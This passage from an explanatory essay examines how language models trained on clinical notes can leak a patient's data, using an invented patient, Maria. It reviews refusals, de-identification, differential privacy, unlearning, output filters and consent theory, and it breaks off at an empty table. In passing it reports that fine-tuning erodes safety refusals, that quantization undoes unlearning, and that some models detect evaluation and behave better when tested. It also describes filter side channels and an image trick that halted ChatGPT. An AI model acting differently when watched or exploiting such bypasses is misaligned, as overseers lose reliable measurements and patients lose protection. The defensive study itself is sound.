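Training a model to decline changes its weights but may not remove the memorised text from them. The model may still contain Maria's note, though it is now less likely to produce it. Researchers have repeatedly got commercial models to disclose information the models would normally decline to give.

Further training can also weaken this reluctance by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models further on ordinary, harmless instructions, then tested them on harmful requests in eleven categories, including privacy violations. Llama 2 went from complying with 0.3% of the requests to 16.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8%.

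A hospital that bought the research group's model might fine-tune it on discharge letters to improve its style. The memorised notes could easily survive this, as most of the memorised guidelines did when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions. The model would also be less likely to withhold them. The hospital would need to repeat the privacy tests after each round of training rather than rely on the seller's results from before the sale.

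If the group published the weights, it could not require anyone to keep the refusals. Users could train the model further for their own purposes, or start from a version that had never learned to decline. A company that runs its model on its own computers can at least correct a failure when someone reports it. Refusals in a published model protect people only from users who leave them in place, so the group would have to filter out the personal data or make the model unlearn it.

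### Whether the lesson carries over

A model that has learned to withhold phone numbers might still mention someone's medical infusion in an email. How far training on some cases carries over to other cases is one of the least settled questions about refusals, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those situations were very different from the test's. Training on documents explaining Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

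If privacy works the same way, a model should learn more from the reasons for keeping a confidence than from thousands of examples of refusing to give out addresses. The result of Lan and colleagues fits this, since their models were trained to reason about the setting and then leaked less on a test they had not trained for. A good score on a privacy benchmark would also be weak evidence if the developer trained on very similar cases. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the examples added to the new Model Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

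Kutasov and colleagues did not study privacy, so their findings may not apply to it. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model which declines in English chat will also decline in Danish, in code or halfway through a long task, and has to test each of these.

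### What a clean test shows

Suppose the research group asks its model 1,000 questions designed to bring out patients' details and finds no leaks. If the true chance of a leak per question is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. The largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

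The model could therefore still leak in up to about 0.3% of answers. On a service that received a million such questions, that would mean up to about 3,000 leaks. For any large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the leak rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a tester would need about three million questions without a failure to show a rate below one in a million.

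The limit also holds only if the tester notices every leak. If the software that checks the answers misses one leak in five, the plausible rate rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and real users may ask in ways the tester did not think of. As Barmina and colleagues note, some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave better in a test than in use.

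Repeating questions about the same few people can make a test look far stronger than it is. If the 1,000 questions consisted of 100 about each of ten randomly chosen patients, the group would have good evidence about those ten, but only ten trials for estimating how many patients in the whole dataset are exposed. Even if the model revealed nothing about the ten, it could plausibly reveal the details of 26% of the patients in the dataset.

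## Safeguards that do not depend on the model declining

The simplest way to protect Maria would have been to remove her name from the note before training, because a model cannot repeat a name it was never given, even if it answers every request. Other safeguards change the training procedure, alter the finished model, check its outputs or restrict who can use it.

### Removing identifiers

De-identification software takes in clinical notes and returns them with names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details deleted or replaced. Fixed rules can find anything with a regular format, and in its draft on scraping the EDPB asks developers to apply such rules while they collect web pages. Rules are worse at finding a name in the middle of a sentence, so newer tools add language models. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a tool that runs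 entirely inside the hospital and returns nothing if any part fails. In tests, the tool found 94% to 99% of the identifying details.

Tools that find identifying text in medical notes can miss more of it when the notes come from a different source than the ones they were developed on. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) trained MedDeID on Dutch hospital notes. It found 98.9% of the identifying text in other hospital notes but 87.0% in notes from primary care. At Stanford, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) built *TIDE 2.0*, which found 88% of identifiers in one set of notes and 77% in a set from a second institution. If 1,000 notes each contained one patient's full name, a tool that missed 1% of names would leave about 10 in place, and one that missed 23% would leave 230.

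The real figures may be worse, because testers score a tool against hand-labelled notes, and the people who label them miss identifiers too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes identifiers that the software missed and the reference labels omitted.

Software that removes names from patient records can miss some, so one remedy is to replace the names it finds with realistic invented ones instead of blanks. If it misses "Maria", a reader cannot easily tell that this name is real. TIDE 2.0 also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so researchers can still see how long a treatment took to work. But the intervals between dates can identify someone. The gaps between births would still single out the woman in medConfidential's example, who has given birth three times.

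Thorough removal of identifiers also deletes some useful text. About 12% of what TIDE 2.0 flagged was not an identifier, and a tool might mislabel the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" as a surname. OpenAI has released a free model, Privacy Filter, for removing personal data from large amounts of general text. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the model performs poorly in languages other than English, and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

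If the hospital had removed Maria's name, the model might still complete her note, but a stranger would not learn whose diagnosis it was. Removing the name would barely hinder her former partner, who has a copy of the note and could delete the name himself before testing whether the rest was in the training data.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication keeps one copy of each repeated document or passage, which removes some of the repetition that causes memorisation. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication takes little compute compared with training.

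The benefit of deduplication for personal details is less clear. Maricato tested two versions of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters for leaks of email addresses and phone numbers. The ordinary version leaked them in 12.8% of 500 documents and the version trained on deduplicated data in 14.0%. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the test was too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. The comparison was also uneven. Deduplication had shrunk the collection from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both models trained on about 300 billion, so the second went through its documents roughly one and a half times.

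Pythia's developers deduplicated their training data by comparing whole documents, but the research group would have to search for repeated passages to catch lines that Maria's doctor copied from one note to another. If her diagnosis appeared in only one note, deduplication would not protect it.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The usual way to achieve it, called DP-SGD, alters every step of training. For each example, the procedure works out a gradient, a list of numbers giving the change to each weight that would best improve the prediction of that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise:

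clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / number of examples in the batch.

Suppose C is 1 and Maria's note produces a gradient of length 10, because the text is unusual and the model predicts it badly. The procedure multiplies the gradient by 0.1, which reduces its length to 1. This clipping limits how much her note can contribute to a step, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the note contributed anything.

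The noise added in private training doesn't grow with the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. This is why private training needs so much computing power. Google researchers Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing the VaultGemma model, advise developers to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than they otherwise would. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences of text in each training step.

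VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and at its release in September 2025 it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with a recent model of the same size and with an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
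| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

Some of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2's design and training data. Google still accepts that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

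Google's differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This means that someone who examines the model can multiply their estimated odds that a given sequence was in the training data by at most about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance. But Google used some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a text that appeared seven times, ε could reach 14, and those odds could grow by a factor of about 1.2 million.

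Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size to VaultGemma. In one case it produced the second half of a long string of random-looking characters, which it could hardly have guessed.

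Both results fit the guarantee, which protects text that appears once and weakens with each additional copy. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurred in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurred in many. If Maria's diagnosis appears in 30 of her notes, protecting each sequence separately may not prevent the model from learning it.

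The guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting all of a person's data, or a larger group's, as one unit whenever possible. A hospital can do this because it files notes by patient, although a mother's notes might mention her daughter's illness. A company that scrapes the web usually cannot tell which pages concern the same person. The same problem arises in later stages of training. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its guarantee covers one prompt, so someone who contributes many gets weaker protection.

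An option that needs less compute is to take an existing model and use differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on the notes. Google has done this with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). The privacy guarantee then covers the notes but not the original training data, so a model that had already memorised Maria's forum posts could still repeat them.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given titles, and checked each claim against the original. For articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with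 ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy on these subjects.

The drop at ε = 16 was small enough to be chance, but human reviewers of a sample also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The model made up false facts in place of those it had failed to learn. A fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The group wants this protection for Maria's diagnosis, but it would also keep the model from learning about a rare side effect that only two patients reported.

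### Penalising what only one record supports

Differential privacy restrains every unusual example, whether the unusual part is a patient's name or a medical pattern worth learning. In September 2026 Ustaomeroglu and colleagues proposed a more selective method for fine-tuning, called TRAP. They split the records into two halves and train a reference model on one. While they train the final model on the other half, they add a penalty for each token:

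penalty = w × max(0, log p − log q − t).

Here p is the probability that the final model gives the token, q is the reference model's probability for it, w sets the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold, usually zero. After "multiple", both models give "sclerosis" a similarly high probability, so there is no penalty. Suppose the final model gives the year of Maria's diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.05. With t at zero, the penalty is about 2.5 times w. The final model could only have reached that probability by memorising her note. Nobody has to mark the sensitive words in advance.

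The researchers tested TRAP on invented job applications, student essays containing personal details, and real clinical cases with invented patient identifiers. For the clinical cases, they measured whether the model had memorised which patient had which diagnosis. TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss of quality. On the essays and clinical cases, differential privacy reached that level only after losing most of the gains from fine-tuning. A dozen other techniques, such as dropout and gradient clipping alone, mostly failed to reduce memorisation.

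These are strong results, and the tests included a model with 8 billion parameters. But TRAP has no mathematical guarantee, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who trains their own models to defeat it. The final model learns from only half the records. The reference model is not protected, so the group would have to keep it private or delete it. All of Maria's notes would also have to be in the same half, because if they were split, both models could learn her diagnosis and the penalty would not apply.

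### Unlearning

If the group discovers Maria's name after training, it can delete the note and retrain the model from the beginning. This removes the note's influence but takes as much computation as the original training. Most unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. A common one trains the model to make each next word of the unwanted text less probable, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities.

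Ideally, after unlearning, a model would behave as if it had never been trained on the note. Tests suggest that many unlearning methods only suppress the answer. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used several methods to try to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights.

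In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning can be undone by quantization, a common step that stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's abilities left it with 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to remove, which rose to 83% after quantization to 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can cancel the changes. A hospital that compressed the group's model to fit its own computers might restore Maria's note without knowing it.

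Bruce Lee and colleagues reported a more durable approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly reset copy to imitate that model's outputs. The copy did not learn the suppressed knowledge because the outputs did not contain it. In some tests, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The tests removed whole areas of ability, such as a language, so it is unclear how well the method would remove one patient's note.

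Unlearning can also reveal that a record was in the training data. If reversed training makes Maria's note far less probable than similar notes the model has never seen, her former partner can take that as evidence that the group tried to remove it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues allow for this in their tests by counting both unusually low and unusually high scores as leaks.

Regulators don't yet treat unlearning as a dependable remedy. The EDPB's July 2026 draft on scraping states that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It says unlearning may become an alternative to retraining or output filters if it can one day guarantee deletion.

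### Output filters

A filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user receives it. One type blocks any answer that shares a long enough passage with the training data, and another blocks names or numbers on a list. Both types work with a finished model and require no change to its weights. Maricato notes that a filter suits leaked phone numbers and email addresses because the model reproduces them exactly.

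A filter that blocks only runs of 50 tokens matching the training data would let through "diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in March 2019", but one that blocks runs of five would stop many ordinary medical sentences. Reworded text is harder to catch. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) argues that even a filter that catches every exact copy leaves training data exposed, because the model can produce the same information with small changes. A user might get around the filter by asking for the text in capital letters or in French.

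A matching filter can disclose what is in the dataset. Maria's former partner could paste in her 2019 note and ask the model to repeat it. If the service returned other notes but blocked this one, he would know that the group had used it, even if the model had memorised nothing. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) describes this weakness and shows that someone could use such a filter to recover secret keys from the training data piece by piece. It also shows that deduplication can invalidate a guarantee of differential privacy, because adding one record may cause the software to delete another.

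Blocking names has other side effects. In 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding when it reached the name David Mayer. The engineer Riley Goodside put the name in faint type inside an image, and ChatGPT ended the conversation when it processed the image. Anyone could have used the same trick on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. For the research group, a list of blocked names would also be a list of patients, so the group would have to protect it as carefully as the notes.

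A filter could instead block any statement about a private person's health, whatever its source. This might stop some inferences as well as memorised text, but it would also block the summaries that doctors need. If someone pastes in Maria's pseudonymous posts, the answer may contain no name for the filter to detect.

### Controlled access

The group could also keep the model in a secure environment, as NHS England did with Foresight, and admit only approved users. It could withhold the model's probabilities, limit the number of questions and record who asked them. These measures reduce the chance that a stranger will obtain Maria's note, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the model.

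Secure hardware can let outsiders check some of what happens inside it. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* introduced such a system in October 2026 for word suggestions on Google's phone keyboard. A Korean-language summary, *Google의 TEE 기반 연합 학습(FL)* (2026), explains that phones encrypt their data, and only a sealed part of the server running a publicly listed program can decrypt it. Outsiders can therefore inspect the code that adds the noise for differential privacy. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best version cut a standard measure of privacy loss to about a third, with no change in typing speed. But the models had at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Attackers might also still learn something from side effects of the hardware, such as timing.

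Restricting access to the group's model does little to prevent inference, because anyone can paste Maria's posts into a different chatbot. Cleaning or protecting the training data does not prevent it either, because a model needs only general medical knowledge to make the inference.

| Safeguard | Repeating Maria's note | Showing that her record was used | Inferring her illness from posts a user supplies |
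|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | The text may still come out, but usually without her name | Little protection against someone who has the note | No effect |
| Removing duplicates | Helps with repeated text, not with a single note | Helps slightly if her text was repeated | No effect |
| Differentially private training | Strong protection if ε is small and covers all her notes | The same | No effect |
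| TRAP | Large reduction in tests, without a guarantee | The same | No effect |
| Retraining without her notes | Prevents it | Prevents it for the new model | No effect |
| Adjusting the weights to unlearn her notes | Often suppresses the text, which may return | May leave a trace of the removal | No effect |
| Output filter | Blocks exact copies but misses rewording | Can reveal membership | Helps only if it blocks statements about health in general |
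| Controlled access | Fewer people can try | Fewer people can try | Prevents it only on this model |

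## Which limits on behaviour follow from the missing consent

None of these safeguards is perfect, so the research group has to decide how much risk it may leave Maria with, and whether it owes her more because nobody asked for her consent. That depends on the source of its duty to limit the model, which could be the terms on which the hospital released the notes, the norms of the clinic, or the harm that a disclosure would do to Maria. A harsher view is that limits on a model's answers come too late if nobody should have trained on the notes at all.

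### Keeping a model to the purpose of its data

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) argues that the conditions on using data should also apply to any model trained on it. In its hypothetical example, a group at a public university hospital records psychiatric patients' voices and trains a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech. The patients volunteered to improve diagnosis and treatment, but the group then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The regulation does apply when the insurer makes a prediction about a particular caller, but someone who needs insurance can hardly refuse consent.

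Their remedy is purpose limitation for models. Whoever trains, uses or passes on a model would have to keep to the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what its original purpose was. The insurer could not avoid the rule by building the voice model into a larger system.

Before training a model, developers would also have to consider how others might misuse it. If they identified a high-risk use, they would have to register the model, and an authority would decide whether they could publish the weights or only offer access through a service they controlled. The Oxford Internet Institute's talk announcement, *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, suggests linking the scheme to the AI Act's database of models.

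The proposal would add a condition to the existing exemptions for research, requiring that a model built from research data be used only for research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier apply this condition both to data from volunteers and to records that a law makes available to researchers. They argue that in either case people would lose trust in research if models built from their data ended up with insurers.

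This rule would stop Maria's group from selling its model to an insurer. It would also protect patients whose records the group never had, because it applies no matter whom the model makes predictions about. A duty based only on what the model had memorised about Maria could not protect those patients.

But purpose limitation restricts what people use a model for and does little to restrict what the model may output. If an approved researcher typed the opening of Maria's note, that would be research use, and the rule alone would not stop the model from completing the note.

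Much also depends on how broadly someone describes the purpose. If a hospital wants the model to predict relapses, the general rule seems to allow it, because Maria's doctor wrote the notes to treat her, but the condition that research models stay in research would forbid it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose, which would cover both uses. The rule is even harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Maria wrote her posts to talk to other gardeners, so a strict reading would bar anyone from training a chatbot on them, while a loose reading would make the chatbot's purpose so wide that the rule would hardly restrict it.

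This argument depends little on Maria's missing consent. The patients in the voice example volunteered, and the authors regard consent as an inadequate safeguard because people under pressure will agree to almost anything. The group is bound by the purpose for which it received the notes. heise online's *Philosopher* reports that Mühlhoff is also concerned that people have not consented to the predictions a model makes about them, the problem behind his idea of predictive privacy.

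### The norms of the clinic and the forum

Another view is that a model's outputs should fit the norms of the setting the information came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses this idea to explain how surveillance can wrong people even in public places. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the moral argument more fully. Nissenbaum sees nothing wrong with information passing between people as long as it does so appropriately, so privacy in her sense is not the same as secrecy.

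The theory starts from existing norms, because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests, but it allows people to challenge them. Anyone judging a new practice should consider who gains and loses, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. In medicine, the purposes of the setting matter most. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own.

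A model that recited clinical notes would therefore damage medicine even if nobody used Maria's diagnosis against her. This reason to limit the model would apply equally if she had signed a consent form. In Nissenbaum's theory, consent is only one of many conditions under which information may properly pass between people, along with others such as confidentiality and legal duty. For example, a doctor may have to report an infectious disease to health officials, which can be appropriate even against the patient's wishes.

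The theory also explains what is wrong with diagnosing Maria from her posts. She told fellow gardeners about her numb hand, and one of them may appropriately suggest a lighter spade. If her employer gets a diagnosis, both the recipient and the type of information have changed, so the fact that each clue was public doesn't settle whether he should have it.

Contextual integrity is less helpful when people disagree about which setting a new technology resembles. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Diamantis considers how judges would apply the theory. They would first look for an older setting with settled norms, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. A company could compare its chatbot to a medical encyclopaedia, while Maria's lawyer could compare it to a doctor who gossips. Even if the judge agreed with Maria, the company could still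 argue that the disclosure served some wider social value. Diamantis expects companies to win such arguments more often than individuals, because they have more money and go to court repeatedly. He does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

Companies can also influence the norms. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk by Noah Apthorpe on "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes users' expectations, for example through misleading design, until a questionable practice seems normal. Apthorpe proposes also asking whether the organisation needs the data at all. The report describes school pupils who were mostly comfortable with how educational software handled their academic data. Some of that acceptance may only have been compliance, because pupils often have to use such software.

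Developers who claim to build contextual integrity into their models often use something simpler. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, reviewed nine earlier studies and judged that only one had adopted the theory's definition of privacy. The others mostly measured leaks of sensitive facts, data minimisation or compliance with the law. The law can differ from privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory "a distant ideal", partly because surveys of what users prefer can also miss what matters morally.

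Surveys give mixed support to the idea that people judge disclosures by their setting. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which people responded to all the elements of her theory, including who received the information. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that people's views on sharing chatbot data did not differ significantly by whether a hospital or a technology company received it, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. Procedural safeguards mattered more. Perhaps people have not yet formed separate norms for chatbots. In a survey of 598 people that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe, participants thought it more appropriate to share what an AI system had inferred about someone's present than what it had predicted about their distant future.

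This uncertainty hardly matters for Maria's note, because medical confidentiality is old and almost everyone understands it. A developer has much less guidance when deciding what a chatbot may infer from a public gardening forum.

### Harm, whatever the source

If the damage to Maria is what matters, it makes no difference whether the model memorised her illness or guessed it. KC and colleagues develop a version of this view. They call a harm compositional if each step that led to it was lawful, the harm would not have happened without every step, and the result broke the rules of the original setting with a real effect on the person. Someone who checks only one step or one company will therefore find nothing wrong. Their main example is the cancer survivor whom an insurer rated as a higher risk.

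Their definition still refers to the setting the information came from. A purer harm-based view would drop that condition, so that only what happens to Maria would matter. Her employer would then have a reason not to act on a guess about her health, and the company behind the chatbot would have a reason not to supply one. The right to reasonable inferences proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt would make part of this a legal duty.

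Harm can also begin before anyone discloses anything. The EDPB's draft on scraping describes a "chilling effect", in which people who want to speak anonymously censor themselves because a model might identify them. Maria, for example, might stop asking other gardeners how they cope with the heat.

However, a duty based only on consequences doesn't cover wrongs that do no measurable harm. Suppose an engineer at the research group gets the model to complete Maria's note out of curiosity, reads the diagnosis and tells nobody. Maria loses nothing and never finds out, but most people would say that he wronged her. Medical confidentiality explains why. A harm-based duty also needs an exception for disclosures that serve the public, because a newspaper that exposes a corrupt minister harms the minister.

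Responsibility is also harder to assign. KC and colleagues list the company that built the model, the company that offers it and the user who asks the question. The same leak can have different legal consequences for a security researcher, a malicious collector of personal data and an ordinary user who receives it by accident. A harm-based duty would naturally fall on whoever could foresee the damage and prevent it, but the model seldom has enough information to do either.

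None of this depends on whether Maria consented to training. Losing her job because a stranger learned her diagnosis would harm her just as much if she had signed a research consent form.

### When nobody should have trained on the data

Some critics would say that if the group had no right to use Maria's notes, it should delete the model or at least not release it, rather than promise to limit what the model reveals. American regulators have ordered deletion before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built with customers' pictures after misleading them about its use of the technology. A company that could keep an unlawful model by adding a filter would have less reason to obey the law before training.

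The EDPB's draft on scraping is more lenient, at least when a developer relies on legitimate interest. If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can change that outcome by reducing the effect on them with measures that go beyond what the law already requires. These include avoiding intrusive websites, deleting unnecessary data early, and limiting memorisation and the repetition of training text. For sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, filters on the finished system's outputs are among the minimum conditions for leniency.

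A July 2026 commentary on Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that output filters and prompt restrictions don't reduce the intrusion at all, because the personal data stays in the weights and the filters only keep it out of the output. It adds that if such measures can satisfy the balancing test, regulators will end up weighing the developer's effort instead of the effect on people.

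The commentary also rejects the Board's comparison with search engines. It argues that the EU's Court of Justice gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data because they can remove a result for a particular person on request, and anyone can check that the result is gone. A developer cannot remove one person from a trained model in the same way.

The objection is right about filters but does not apply to every measure on the EDPB's list. Leaving out forums about illness or removing duplicates changes what the weights contain, while a filter changes only what users see. A filter can still help Maria if the developer keeps the weights private, because fewer strangers will see her diagnosis. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter, so the filter should not count at all.

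A filter also cannot justify using data that the developer never needed, because necessity must be settled before interests are weighed. Maria's group did not need her name, so blocking the name later would not make up for leaving it in the notes.

The contrast with search engines is less sharp than the commentary suggests, because delisting also hides information without deleting it. A delisted page stays on the web and can still come up in searches that don't use the person's name. The important difference is that Maria can search for her name and see that the link has gone, but she can't try every wording that might bring her diagnosis out of a model.

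Deleting the model is a reasonable remedy for unjustified training, but the missing consent alone does not show that the training was unjustified. If the group had a legal basis and met the research conditions, it was entitled to use some form of Maria's notes. Its clearest failure was leaving her name in. Retraining without the name would correct that and preserve research that might help thousands of other patients. The case for deleting the model would be much stronger if the group had no right to use any of the notes.

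### What a signature would change

Ines, another invented patient, signed a form that allowed the hospital to share her notes with the group, and the group to train a model on them for research on multiple sclerosis. She did not agree to the model revealing her notes to her neighbours. The GDPR's rules on security, accuracy and data minimisation apply whatever the legal basis, so they protect her as much as they protect Maria. Most of the duty to stop the model from reciting notes is therefore the same for both women.

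The group might still owe Maria more. It might have to prove more, it might have to expose her to less risk, and she might have a stronger claim to object.

A developer without consent often has more to prove. For Ines, the group must show that her consent was valid. A company that trains on Maria's forum posts under legitimate interest must instead show that its interests outweigh hers, and it can't do that convincingly without evidence of how often the model reveals personal details. If her interests outweigh the company's, it must add measures it would not otherwise have needed. The Privacy World commentary warns that in practice a developer might satisfy regulators with a good record of its efforts, even if the model exposes people just as much.

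The extra burden depends on the legal basis, however. A public university that relies on a research task set by law must show that it needs Maria's data and has put the research safeguards in place, but it does not have to balance its interests against hers in the same way. In both cases, the developer has more to test and document because consent is missing, but the lack of consent does not create a separate list of things the model may not say.

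The argument about risk is stronger. Suppose the dataset covers 4,000 patients, and each has a one in 1,000 chance that someone will extract their diagnosis during the model's lifetime. On average, four patients will be exposed. If the group had told the patients this figure and they had agreed, they would have accepted the risk for the sake of the research. Instead, the group made that choice for Maria without her consent.

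Under American research rules, an ethics board may waive consent only if the study exposes people to no more risk than they meet in daily life or routine examinations. Researchers who obtain consent may expose participants to greater risks. By the same reasoning, the group should accept less risk of a leak for Maria than it could reasonably ask Ines to accept.

But Ines accepted only the risks the form described. If the form promised that her records would stay confidential, she did not accept any chance that the model would recite them, and in this respect she is in the same position as Maria. The group also cannot easily protect the two women to different levels within one model, because the weights do not record who signed. The group would have to train the whole model to the standard Maria is owed, or leave out the patients who did not consent.

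The claim to object is more complicated, because European law makes it easier for Ines, who agreed, to withdraw than for Maria, who was never asked, to object. Ines can withdraw her consent at any time without giving a reason. The group must then stop relying on it, although the training it has already done remains lawful. Maria has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the researchers can sometimes refuse.

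Morally, this seems the wrong way round, because Ines had a chance to refuse before training and Maria did not. The EDPB's draft on scraping would partly correct this for web data. It suggests that developers offer people a right to object in advance, for example through a list where they can identify their accounts before any data is collected. Maria's group could do something similar by having the hospital write to patients and waiting a few weeks before training. Offering this chance to object is the duty that follows most directly from the missing consent, and it would take little effort compared with retraining.

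### What broad refusal would cost

A model that refused to discuss anyone who had not agreed to be in its training data could discuss almost no one, including ministers, who do not consent to every article about a scandal. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does not require a model to refuse in this way. She notes that voters expect to know how their representatives vote, although they expect their own votes to be secret. She does not see publishing a politician's voting record as a loss of privacy that a public benefit must outweigh.

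The law also allows for such disclosures. The EDPB tells developers to consider whether someone is a public figure when they judge what that person could expect. It cites a court ruling that requires a search engine, when asked to remove a link to sensitive data, to check whether the link is strictly necessary to protect the public's freedom of information. A chatbot operator needs similar discretion. If a president hid a serious illness while in office, a model that refused to discuss any politician's health would protect the president by withholding that information from voters.

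Private people's information can matter to others too. Sophia Wushanley, in a talk that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, considers a doctor who must decide whether to tell health officials, or people who may have been exposed, about a patient's disease. Nissenbaum would say that an appropriate disclosure respects privacy. Wushanley would instead accept that privacy often blocks useful sharing, and would weigh it against public safety and other values. Both approaches sometimes allow the doctor to disclose the disease, which a blanket refusal to share private people's information would rule out.

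Training the model to avoid every mention of a person's health would also hurt researchers, because it would defeat the purpose for which the exemption allowed their work. Maria's group built the model to find connections between symptoms, treatments and outcomes, so it must answer questions about multiple sclerosis and may need to summarise a patient's notes for the research team. Models already decline some harmless requests, and a broader rule would make them decline more.

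Refusals can even make it harder for Maria to exercise her own rights. If she asks the public model what it contains about her, it should decline because it cannot check who she is. The operator must not treat that refusal as an answer to a formal access request. The EDPB notes that, under the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify people need not collect extra information just to answer such requests. But if Maria supplies details that identify her, such as her forum pseudonym or a copy of her note, the usual rights apply again.

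The developer could then give the model the opening of the note and see whether it supplies the rest. The developer should switch off the output filter for this test and, if possible, use a version from before the model was trained to refuse. Otherwise, the safeguards that hide her diagnosis from strangers would also hide it from her.

### The duties in Maria's case

The four positions put different duties on different people. In the table, the first column gives the ground of each duty.

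| Ground of the duty | Repeating Maria's note | Showing that her record was used | Inferring her illness from pasted posts | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
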